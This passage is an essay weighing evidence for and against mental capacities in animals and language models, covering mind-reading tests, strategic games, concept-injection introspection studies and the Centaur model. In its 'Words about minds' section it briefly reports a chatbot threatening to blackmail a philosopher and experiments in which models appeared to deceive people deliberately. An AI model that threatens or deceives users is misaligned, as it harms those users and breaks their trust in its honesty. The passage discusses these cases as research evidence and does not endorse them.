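It is harder to say how strong the evidence must be before a government protects a whole group of animals. In 2017 Birch suggested requiring at least one credible indicator of sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, in at least one species of the relevant order, such as the order that includes crabs and lobsters. Michael Woodruff thought this was too weak and wanted more indicators. Rachael Brown objected that it could be too strong where there are several weak signs of sentience but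 no credible one. The law of likelihood supports part of Brown's point. Five independent signs that each favour sentience by a ratio of 1.5 together favour it by about 7.6, more than one sign with a ratio of 5.

Birch's proposal is for research with clear policy applications, so "accept" has to be read as accepting a claim for the purposes of a policy. A scientist whose only reason for announcing that crabs feel pain was that stunning them is cheap would mislead readers facing a different decision. Reporting the probability, say 20%, would be more useful, because readers could then weigh the consequences of being wrong in their own case.

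### A check in both directions

Another defence of the bias is that it helps psychologists as a group. Dewey's *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* (anthropectomy is another name for anthropodenial) argues that research benefits most from competition between principles with opposite biases. Individual psychologists therefore have reason to pursue whichever principle suits their hunches. Courts work similarly, with one lawyer arguing for conviction and another for acquittal.

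This gives some psychologists a reason to work by the canon, but only if others work against it. If every student learns the canon and none learns its opposite, there is little competition. Psychologists who argue for one side also do not decide which side is right, just as lawyers do not decide the verdict. A hunch may be a good reason to spend years looking for a lower explanation, but it does not give anyone else a reason to believe that explanation.

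The argument from human bias is still useful as advice about procedure. Before crediting an animal with a higher capacity, psychologists should state a specific lower explanation and test it, because intuition may not suggest one. They should also check whether humans would meet the same standard under the same conditions before they deny the capacity. They should put more effort into the check that guards against the mistake they are more likely to make, which is probably the first check for a fluent chatbot and the second for an ant.

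## Can simplicity decide between readings of language-model behaviour?

People on both sides of disagreements about fluent chatbots often appeal to simplicity. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call the view that models understand nothing the most parsimonious explanation, though they argue against it. On this view, if "dog" usually follows "The best pet is a" in the training text, the model will probably write "dog", and we need not suppose that it knows anything about pets.

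At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that sophisticated models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Such readings can be simple in a different way. Suppose a user mentions a bad forecast, and the model then recommends an umbrella and the bus and advises against a picnic. The single belief that it will rain explains all three answers, whereas a deflationist may need a separate verbal pattern for each.

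Models sometimes behave very differently after a small change in wording, which makes it hard to attribute stable goals to them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest one reply, that all the different outputs come from a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. They also describe an alternative, that the outputs come from a mix of competing tendencies produced by different stages of training and by the instructions in the prompt. The single goal looks simpler, but almost any answer might please somebody. Until someone specifies which answers would please this user, the hypothesis can explain many outputs only because it rules out so few.

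The same conflict arose over chimpanzees, where one side counted kinds of mental state and the other counted behavioural rules. Nobody has a rule for weighing one count against the other in models either. A model may also have something between a single capacity and many separate patterns. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that neural networks often understand things, but that their understanding is "fractured", or spread over fragments that each work in a limited range of cases. Similarly, a student might solve an equation in a maths lesson but fail to recognise it in physics. Freeborn's hypothesis is about neural networks in general, and he thinks language models need separate treatment.

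### "It only predicts the next word"

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes several researchers who think that describing how models work makes talk of minds unnecessary. One, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, called a language model "just a statistical algorithm". Critics have nicknamed such arguments "Justaism".

"It only predicts the next word" describes what developers train a model to do, not how the model does it. The psychologists Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare the claim to calling humans "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that we can't think, because a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

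Predicting the next word also covers many different tasks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and that continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic. A model might predict "4" in the first case by adding or by recalling a string that appeared often in its training data.

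The law of likelihood shows why the phrase cannot settle the dispute. In the story of the woman whose brother moved her keys, a model would be predicting the next word whether it represented her beliefs or matched the story to similar ones, so the fact that it predicts words favours neither reading. "The model predicts words" is a safer claim than "the model predicts words and represents beliefs" only because it leaves out beliefs, so it is also compatible with the richer reading.

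Shevlin makes a related point with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982 Marr separated what a system does, the steps by which it does it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, our sense of temperature tells us whether we are too hot or too cold by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and nerve cells carry those signals. A complete account of the nerve cells would not show that nobody ever feels cold. Similarly, a complete account of a model's calculations would not by itself show that the model has no beliefs.

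The phrase is also often inaccurate. Hussain and colleagues note that, after the initial training on text, developers usually train models further, using people's ratings of the models' answers and automatic rewards for correct ones. But "it is trained to give correct answers" also describes an objective, so a defender of the richer reading can't settle the matter with it either.

A deflationist can do better by naming a mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe one in which the model relies on counts of how often particular word sequences occur. This is a real rival to the richer readings because a system that relied only on such counts should do badly with sequences it had not been trained on.

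### Is "real understanding" an idle posit?

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), uses Ockham's razor against the sceptics. Someone who says that a model merely mimics understanding must think that real understanding involves an extra property that the model lacks. Gilestro asks what this property is. If neither the model's behaviour nor its internal workings could show whether the property was present, then in his view sceptics have invented it to protect a verdict they had already reached.

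His starkest example is the poet Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston and published a book of poems in 1773. Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Jefferson did not say what in a poem of hers would have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments. He is not comparing the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything at stake in debates about AI.

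He also states the argument in Bayesian terms. Let I be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent in a functional sense, meaning that it can achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments. Let B be the evidence from its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(I|B, M) ∝ Pr(B, M|I) × Pr(I),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The sceptic now adds an "essence", E, which a system must have to be really intelligent. Since E has no observable consequences,

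Pr(B, M|I, E) = Pr(B, M|I, not E).

The likelihood ratio for E is therefore 1, whatever the evidence. A sceptic who initially gives E a probability of 0.1 will still give it 0.1 after a million conversations with the model and a complete study of its workings. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, because no amount of data could reveal its value.

Gilestro does not object to everything unobservable. Nobody can see dark matter, but its gravity bends light, so astronomers have evidence for it beyond the problem it was introduced to solve. A sceptic could defend "real understanding" similarly by predicting what a system that had it would do differently.

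### What the argument leaves standing

If E really is idle, the evidence gives no reason to say either that a model has it or that the model lacks it. In Sober's terms, this supports a razor of silence and not a razor of denial. Gilestro aims the argument at sceptics, but it applies equally to an enthusiast who insists that a model "truly" understands and cannot say what difference "truly" makes.

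Gilestro sometimes draws a stronger conclusion. He says that without the extra property, "mimics" means only "does the same thing as". That is reasonable for two systems that match in every observable respect, including their mechanisms, but no existing model matches a human so closely. Beckmann and Queloz think that models have forms of understanding, but that these are radically different from ours. Two students may both answer 56 to 7 × 8, one by multiplying and the other by reciting a table. The difference will probably show when they try 17 × 18.

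The argument therefore does not count against a sceptic who proposes a rival mechanism that makes different predictions. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

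A sceptic might have predicted this by hypothesising that the models were matching the riddle to a familiar one. If matching gives the old answer a probability of 0.8 and working through the altered story gives it a probability of 0.2 (invented figures), the result favours matching by a factor of 4. Gilestro would not object to this sceptic, who posits no hidden essence, because he says that a sceptic who specifies what evidence would count is "doing science". He also lists objections he does not claim to refute, such as that a model's words are unconnected to perception and action, or that tests reward fluency more than intelligence.

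### Brittle behaviour and training history

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common strategies for explaining away apparent signs of a mind in a model. They find that each has some force but neither is decisive.

The robustness strategy starts from brittle behaviour. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's may have memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model passes a test of mind-reading but fails a slightly reworded version, mind-reading may no longer be the best explanation of its success.

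But a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Older models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks, which for this word might be "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues regard this as more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. The models that failed the altered riddle may have made the same sort of mistake, by jumping to an answer they had learned. It is also unclear which failures matter, because psychologists disagree about how much of human belief or mind-reading a system must share to count as having the capacity.

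These replies show that a failure doesn't refute the richer reading, but a failure can still be evidence against it. Suppose a model that reads minds would fail a reworded test with probability 0.2, and a model that relies on memorised examples would fail with probability 0.6. One failure then favours memorisation by a factor of 3, and three independent failures favour it by a factor of 27. An excuse for one failure may not work for the next. For example, the way models receive text explains their mistakes about letters, but not about who died in a car crash.

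The etiological strategy appeals to the model's history. In one version, the history explains the behaviour without a mental state. For example, the model writes that it is in pain because its training text contains many people writing that they are in pain. In another version, the history rules the mental state out. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, partly because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

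Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model's training history makes it unnecessary to posit a mental state only if the historical and mental explanations compete and the historical one is better. Often they don't compete, because a model could have learned to reason while learning to predict text. When they do compete, people usually prefer the historical explanation because it is simpler, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It was trained on a great deal of text" would explain a wrong answer as well as a right one, so it predicts neither, whereas "It has a theory of mind" at least leads us to expect success on other tests of the same ability.

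This comparison is slightly too favourable to the richer reading. Without further assumptions, the hypothesis that a model has a theory of mind predicts as little as the same hypothesis about a jay. Both sides have to state their hypotheses in more detail before anyone can compare the likelihoods.

The claim that a model's history rules out a mental state depends on disputed premises. Bender and colleagues assumed that models do not represent their readers' states of mind, but a model might learn to represent them when developers train it on people's ratings. Others argue that models can't feel pain because they have no bodies, although cognitive scientists disagree about whether feeling requires a body.

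A model's training history considerably weakens one kind of evidence, which is what the model says about itself. Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, points out that people constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their text would do so whether or not it had any. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business, and the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body. If a model would probably write "I feel happy" whether or not it was happy, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the sentence is very weak evidence that the model is happy.

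These writers criticise the sceptics' default but come close to setting up one of their own. Grzankowski and colleagues think it is appropriate to start by attributing a mind to a system that appears to have one, unless there is special reason to think the appearance misleading. They limit this to states such as belief and desire, on undemanding accounts of what those are. Gilestro proposes asking which failures would justify revising "the default attribution downward". Both proposals resemble a milder form of Fodor's reversed canon. An evidentialist would agree that denying minds to models requires evidence, but would add that attributing minds to them does too.

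### What could supply priors instead?

Sober holds that simplicity matters only where facts about the subject make it relevant to the truth. For animals, many of those facts concern ancestry. Language models share no ancestor with us, so the argument for taking human empathy as evidence of chimpanzee empathy does not apply to them.

Models are also connected to humans through the text that people wrote. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information without creating any. They argue that even a new sentence could take its meaning from the human text behind it, but they think this view is harder to defend when a model refers to something new.

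Training on human text makes humanlike output likely with or without a humanlike mechanism. Suppose a tactful reply to a grieving user has a probability of 0.9 if the model represents the user's feelings, and 0.8 if it has only learned how people write to the bereaved. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1. If a creature that had never encountered human behaviour did something equally considerate, it could not have copied a human pattern, so the second probability might be 0.01 and the ratio 90. (The figures are invented, and the comparison is an inference from how models learn, not a finding about any of them.) The model's output is therefore weak evidence of a humanlike mechanism, but that doesn't make such a mechanism improbable, because learning from human examples can produce the ability itself, as it does for most children who learn arithmetic from worked examples.

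The size of a model provides firmer information. Gilestro says Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't be a complete record of that text. That justifies a very low prior for the hypothesis that the model looks up every answer. The difference in size doesn't rule out memorising particular passages, and it doesn't establish understanding, since ordinary file-compression programs also store text in less space.

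Facts about how developers built a model can also influence priors. Gilestro imagines the same model arriving on an alien probe, its origin unknown, and suspects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He accepts that origin is evidence, but questions how much it should count once researchers have studied the model's behaviour and mechanism. He says at one point that evidence about the mechanism should determine the prior, but his formula includes it in the likelihood. Either method is legitimate, but using both would count the same evidence twice.

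Training may be the best source of priors. Goldstein and Levinstein compare it to natural selection because it keeps settings that reduce prediction errors, although it adjusts them in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if doing so helps it predict text. Clatterbuck and Sober found a similar premise in Morgan, that a new faculty evolves only if it brings an advantage.

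If that is right, the prior for a capacity should depend on how much it would improve prediction beyond what shortcuts achieve. Suppose one word in 1,000 depends on what somebody in the text believes, and that shortcuts predict 95% of these words correctly while representing beliefs would raise this to 99%. The improvement is only 4 words in 100,000, but over a trillion words it would prevent 40 million errors. Whether training would find the better method depends on how hard it is to learn and how much of the model's capacity it would use. Nobody can yet turn this into a precise prior, but it gives some reason to take mind-reading in models seriously. That reason rests on what training rewards, not on whether mind-reading is a higher or lower capacity.

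The same reasoning may give a different answer for metacognition. When "I'm not sure" appears in a book, it expresses the writer's doubt. A model that learns to predict the phrase is learning when writers hesitate, which need not involve monitoring its own uncertainty. Later training could change this if it rewarded correct answers, penalised wrong ones and let the model decline to answer, because detecting when it was likely to be wrong would then increase the model's reward. So the prior for metacognition should depend on how developers trained the particular model. This is again an inference from the incentives in training, and a capacity could also arise as a by-product of something else that training rewarded.

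Training may favour simple mechanisms in some cases, which would give simplicity the kind of factual backing that Sober asks for. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly becomes able to handle new ones. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, apparently because it has replaced many memorised answers with one general method. Here the simpler mechanism looks more like understanding. But researchers have seen grokking only under certain conditions, and Freeborn expects networks to end up with many fragments more often than with a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a suggestion that a network trained on the board game Othello chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules. Researchers therefore have to examine a network to find out how simple its mechanism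 is.

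## How can rival readings of language-model behaviour be tested against each other?

Because language models learn from human text, their humanlike output is usually weak evidence for either reading. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raised this problem about tests for sentience and call it the gaming problem. A chimpanzee choosing between two tunnels has never read about how humans would choose, but a language model taking a psychological test may have been trained on thousands of discussions of that test.

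Collecting more of the same output adds little evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.9 probability of saying it feels unsure of an answer if it monitors its own states, and 0.85 if it only imitates people. One such report favours self-monitoring only slightly. Fifty independent reports would favour it by about 17 to 1, but these reports aren't independent, because if imitation produced the first one, it will probably produce the other forty-nine too.

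Suppose researchers plant a concept, such as bread, inside a model, and the model reports it. Nothing in the model's input text mentions bread, so imitation alone makes this report improbable. If the report has a probability of 0.2 for a model that monitors its own states and 0.01 for one that only imitates people, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a prior probability of 0.1 that the model monitors its own states rises to about 0.69. To separate the two readings, researchers therefore need to change something inside the model or find a task for which human text supplies no answer to copy.

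### Mind-reading in stories

The earliest tests of mind-reading in models used stories like the one about the woman whose brother moved her keys. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* recounts several results. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 did as well as six-year-old children on stories about false beliefs. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues added other tests, such as recognising irony. The best models did at least as well as people on everything except recognising a faux pas, as when someone criticises a pair of curtains without realising that the listener has just bought them. Even there, Strachan's team suspected that the models had an ability they were failing to show. Winnie Street and colleagues used questions with up to six layers of mental states, as in "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine…". GPT-4 answered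 93% of the six-layer questions correctly, compared with 82% for people.

Psychologists have used some of these stories for decades, and encyclopedias explain the answers. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to the stories made an older model, GPT-3.5, do much worse, which suggests that it had memorised the familiar versions. Later researchers tried to address this, but even a new story may have a familiar structure. High scores on new stories are good evidence against simple memorising, but they hardly favour mind-reading over flexible imitation of how people write about beliefs.

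### Mind-reading in games

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which a player has to act on its predictions about an opponent. They compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of a few models.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The simplest player repeats whatever has been rewarded. A second kind keeps track of how often the employer inspects. A third also considers how its own choices affect the employer, and might work for a few rounds so that the employer inspects less, then shirk. The employer was a computer program that used this third strategy, and each game lasted 150 rounds.

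The researchers turned each strategy into a mathematical model, added one for a player that never learns, and checked which best predicted each group's choices. They also told some of the language models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Rounds worked | Rounds in which it changed its choice | Average payoff (0 to 1) | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
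| People | 34% | 46% | 0.55 | Considers its own influence |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.53 | Considers its own influence |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.37 | Repeats what paid |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | 47% | 70% | 0.56 | Considers its own influence |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.36 | Repeats what paid |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | 40% | 39% | 0.50 | Tracks the employer |

GPT-5's choices, like people's, fitted the most sophisticated strategy best, even though GPT-5 had no extra instruction. Sohail and colleagues' reported scores imply that this strategy gave each of GPT-5's choices a typical probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the strategy that never learns. The difference is slight for one choice, but over 15,000 choices it is overwhelming evidence that GPT-5 was responding to its opponent.

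The payoffs are weaker evidence, because every model that received the extra instruction earned more with it, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Google's Gemini did worse than chance. DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, so it may have earned more just because it started to vary its choices.

The strategy that best predicts a model's choices can also be a poor description of its behaviour. "Repeats what paid" predicted DeepSeek's original choices better than the alternatives. But a simulated player using that strategy worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1%. The simulation of GPT-5 was much closer, although it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

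The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z when models played. The opponents were programs at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and it did better against the more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse. But the conditions favoured GPT-5. It could see a list of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Each person also had to adjust to all three opponents in turn, while each run of GPT-5 faced only one.

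These games reduce the gaming problem, since a list of letters and scores offers little human conversation to imitate. But a player can beat a program by working out what makes it choose J, without attributing any beliefs to it. The same difficulty arose with chimpanzees, whose choices might depend on a competitor's line of gaze rather than on what the competitor sees. The study is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 tracked how its opponents responded to its choices, but it only slightly favours mind-reading over sophisticated behaviour-reading. Sohail and colleagues say they could not study the mechanism because the companies do not release the models' inner workings. They finished collecting data in October 2025, so the results do not cover newer models.

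### Words about minds

Tiehen argues that models pass the story tests by a different mechanism from ours. Tiehen starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn about causes from statistics alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain show that between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more probable on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The prayers need not have caused the rain, because droughts there lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. The statistics fit both explanations, so a system with only the statistics could not tell which was right.

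Tiehen takes a theory of mind to be a theory of how beliefs, desires and feelings cause behaviour. If models learn only statistics, they cannot have such a theory, but they can still answer questions about Sally's beliefs because they have learned which words go with "belief". People have to infer from Joanna's crying that she is in pain, whereas a model finds the word "pain" next to the word "crying" in the text.

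Tiehen also says that a model with a theory of mind should use it constantly outside tests, pleading, bargaining, lying or making threats to get what it wants from people. He sees little sign of this. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher that it could blackmail him, but did nothing to carry out the threat.

Researchers can look for the predicted behaviour, but a lack of threats is only weak evidence against mind-reading. The prediction assumes that the model has goals that manipulation would serve, and that its developers have not trained it to behave well. Most people have a theory of mind and seldom threaten anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with mind-reading would refrain from manipulation with probability 0.8, and a model without it with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio against mind-reading, given that the model refrains, is then only about 1.2 to 1.

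A threat would not be strong evidence for mind-reading either, because models are trained on text that contains many threats. A model that kept up a deception and adapted it to what a particular person knew would provide stronger evidence. Tiehen accepts that lying in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence than a test score. He also accepts that 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models appeared to deceive people deliberately, may be relevant.

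The premise about causes is also disputed, as Tiehen acknowledges. Some human text reports what happened when people intervened in the world, and a model trained by rewarding its actions intervenes too. Tiehen's mechanism is a serious rival to mind-reading as an explanation of the story tests. It explains GPT-5's play less well, because a record of moves and payoffs contains hardly any words about minds.

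### Planting a concept

Metacognition is easier to test by intervention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first released in October 2025) tested whether Anthropic's models could detect concepts planted in them. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. To find a pattern that represented a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while it was answering whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

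With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey planted no concept, Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

An unreliable ability can still produce strong evidence that it exists. A model that monitors itself might succeed only one time in five, but a model that only imitates people would hardly ever succeed. With invented probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 for these successes, each success favours self-monitoring by 20 to 1, while each failure counts against it by only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. One success and four failures together still favour self-monitoring by more than 8 to 1.

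This calculation assumes that imitation is the only rival, but there are also first-order explanations, on which the planted pattern changes the model's output without the model monitoring anything. The pattern might make the model answer yes to any question, so Lindsey planted concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The models did not answer yes more often. Or the pattern might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey therefore told Claude Opus 4.1 that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still reported the planted one in 18% of 50 trials. The model also could not have worked out the answer by reading its own reply, because it reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept.

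Lindsey also ran an experiment without asking the model to look for planted thoughts. He showed it a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had planted the concept of bread in its activations before the reply, but not if he planted it afterwards. The text was the same in every case, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. The test resembles the one in which apes saw identical barriers but had learned different things about them.

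Lindsey's strictest criterion is that a model's report about itself must come from an internal representation of its own state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of that tendency. The answer is correct, but the model has not recognised anything about itself. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a yes. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

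### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen3 reported a planted thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 in 4% to 32%, depending on where in the network the researchers planted it. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When nothing was planted, neither model falsely reported a thought in any trial (30 for Qwen3 and 50 for Llama 3.1).

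As one control, they asked the model whether another model had received an injected thought. When they planted a concept in certain parts of the network, the model said yes as often as it did when asked about itself. There, the planted pattern seems only to have made the model more willing to agree with questions of this kind. Even in the parts that gave clearer results, Qwen3 sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands (29% of the time at one setting) or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%), but it said yes more often to the question about its own thoughts than to any of the control questions.

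That difference is the evidence for introspection, and it is smaller than a false-alarm rate of zero suggests. If the bias alone produced a yes in 29% of trials, and real detection raised this to 50%, a single yes would favour detection by only about 1.7 to 1. Many trials together could still provide strong evidence.

The models' errors are evidence about what kind of detection this might be. Three quarters of Qwen3's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama 3.1's most common wrong guess. A model that could partly tell what the researchers had planted should instead make related mistakes, such as saying "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald also removed the planted pattern just before Qwen3 began to answer. Qwen3 still reported an injected thought about as often, but for the later parts of the network it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also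 came later in the reply than wrong ones, as late as the 43rd word on average, compared with about the 12th.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it. If the pattern is still present as they write, it may steer them towards the right word; otherwise they guess. Lindsey's figure of 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected and named the concept. On this account, detection is evidence of self-monitoring, and naming the concept adds little to that evidence.

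Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many different prompts. Detection was strongest when a model played the assistant role its developers had trained it for, which suggests that this later training brings out the ability. Lindsey had found that models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better overall than if they could not detect anything. This counts against the idea that the ability is just imitation of introspective human writing, because those models had learned from the same sort of writing.

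The evidence strongly favours the view that some models can detect a disturbance in their own processing over the view that their reports are only imitation. Such detection is metacognition in a minimal sense. The evidence that models represent their thoughts as thoughts is much weaker, because a system can detect a disturbance in itself without any concept of itself, as a smoke alarm can detect a fire in its own casing. We can also infer little from it about everyday statements such as "I'm not sure", which models make when nobody has planted a disturbance.

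### When a close fit decides nothing

A model might also match people's choices in great detail, including their mistakes. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, comes close to this. They further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than ten million human choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data, often better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Its creators saw it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

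Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments to do this. When they removed the instructions from four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of keys people had pressed, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, which might include people's tendency to repeat their last choice or to alternate.

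The result with only the list of keys is the most informative, because the list has no information about trees or gardens. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, and Centaur kept predicting human choices. They interpret this as a failure to follow instructions, but Centaur's task is to predict what a participant did next, and these participants were obviously not pressing J every time. A sensible human reader might have ignored the order too. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it must have used them to some extent.

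Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether other systems could match Centaur's fit. They chose a task in which people pick a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then pick an alien who may have treasure. They gave five general-purpose models information about the task's rewards but did not train them on human choices. When the results are converted into probabilities, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.60 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.58 for the best general-purpose model and 0.54 for a specialised psychological model.

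Da Pelo and colleagues point out that these numbers are only roughly comparable, because they had to estimate the general-purpose models' probabilities from repeated answers rather than read them directly. The fit fell almost to chance when they withheld information about the rewards. Still, if systems trained in different ways predict people almost equally well, good prediction can't show which of them, if any, works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer a human mechanism from human-like performance.

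Signature testing does not solve the problem here, because Centaur was trained to predict human choices, right or wrong, and so would have learned to reproduce common human errors whatever its mechanism. The cases where it differs from people are more informative. Science (2025) reported critics' objections that Centaur can recall far more digits and respond much faster than people can. A system with a human-like short-term memory would be very unlikely to recall so many digits, so its recall strongly favours a different memory mechanism. For the choice tasks, the evidence moderately favours the view that Centaur relies at least partly on superficial patterns.

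### When the test causes the failure

A poor score can be as misleading as a good one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three ways in which a model can fail a test of an ability it has:

- The test may require a second ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. They often got better results by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question requires a model to make explicit judgements about grammar, which is different from being sensitive to grammar.
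- The model may not have enough computation. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps of processing and "glow sticks" after more.
- Another process may interfere. A network can learn a general method for a type of arithmetic and still give wrong answers, because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

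Researchers may also test people and models under different conditions, a mistake psychologists had made in comparing apes with children. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

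As with animals, a failure is weak evidence against an ability if the test suits the subject badly. But anyone can excuse a failure this way, so the excuse needs its own evidence. The best evidence is that the model succeeds once researchers remove the supposed obstacle, as Lampinen's models did. Another dispute concerns puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting through the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. If so, models should do well again when given a counting tool. If they still failed, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be more plausible.

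### Doing it differently

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it does not perform the task the way humans do. An ability requires a method that works in new cases, so a system that only looks up memorised sums cannot really add, but one with a general method of addition can, even if no human has ever used that method.

Whether a model has an ability is a separate question from whether it works as we do. Da Pelo and colleagues remark that aeroplanes cannot explain how birds fly because they fly by different mechanisms, but aeroplanes do fly. Their evidence about Centaur bears mainly on whether it works like a human mind. Tiehen goes further and concludes that models have no theory of mind at all, which follows only if having one requires the causal theory that humans use. If a model could work out by some other method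 what strangers believed in unfamiliar situations, it would be odd to deny that it read minds.

Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside models to settle such questions, with the caution that researchers can find a pattern in a network that plays little part in what the network does. Sohail and colleagues mention studies that found activity in open models corresponding to another person's perspective. To show that a model uses such activity, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model's answers change, as Lindsey did by planting concepts.

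### Advice from research on animals

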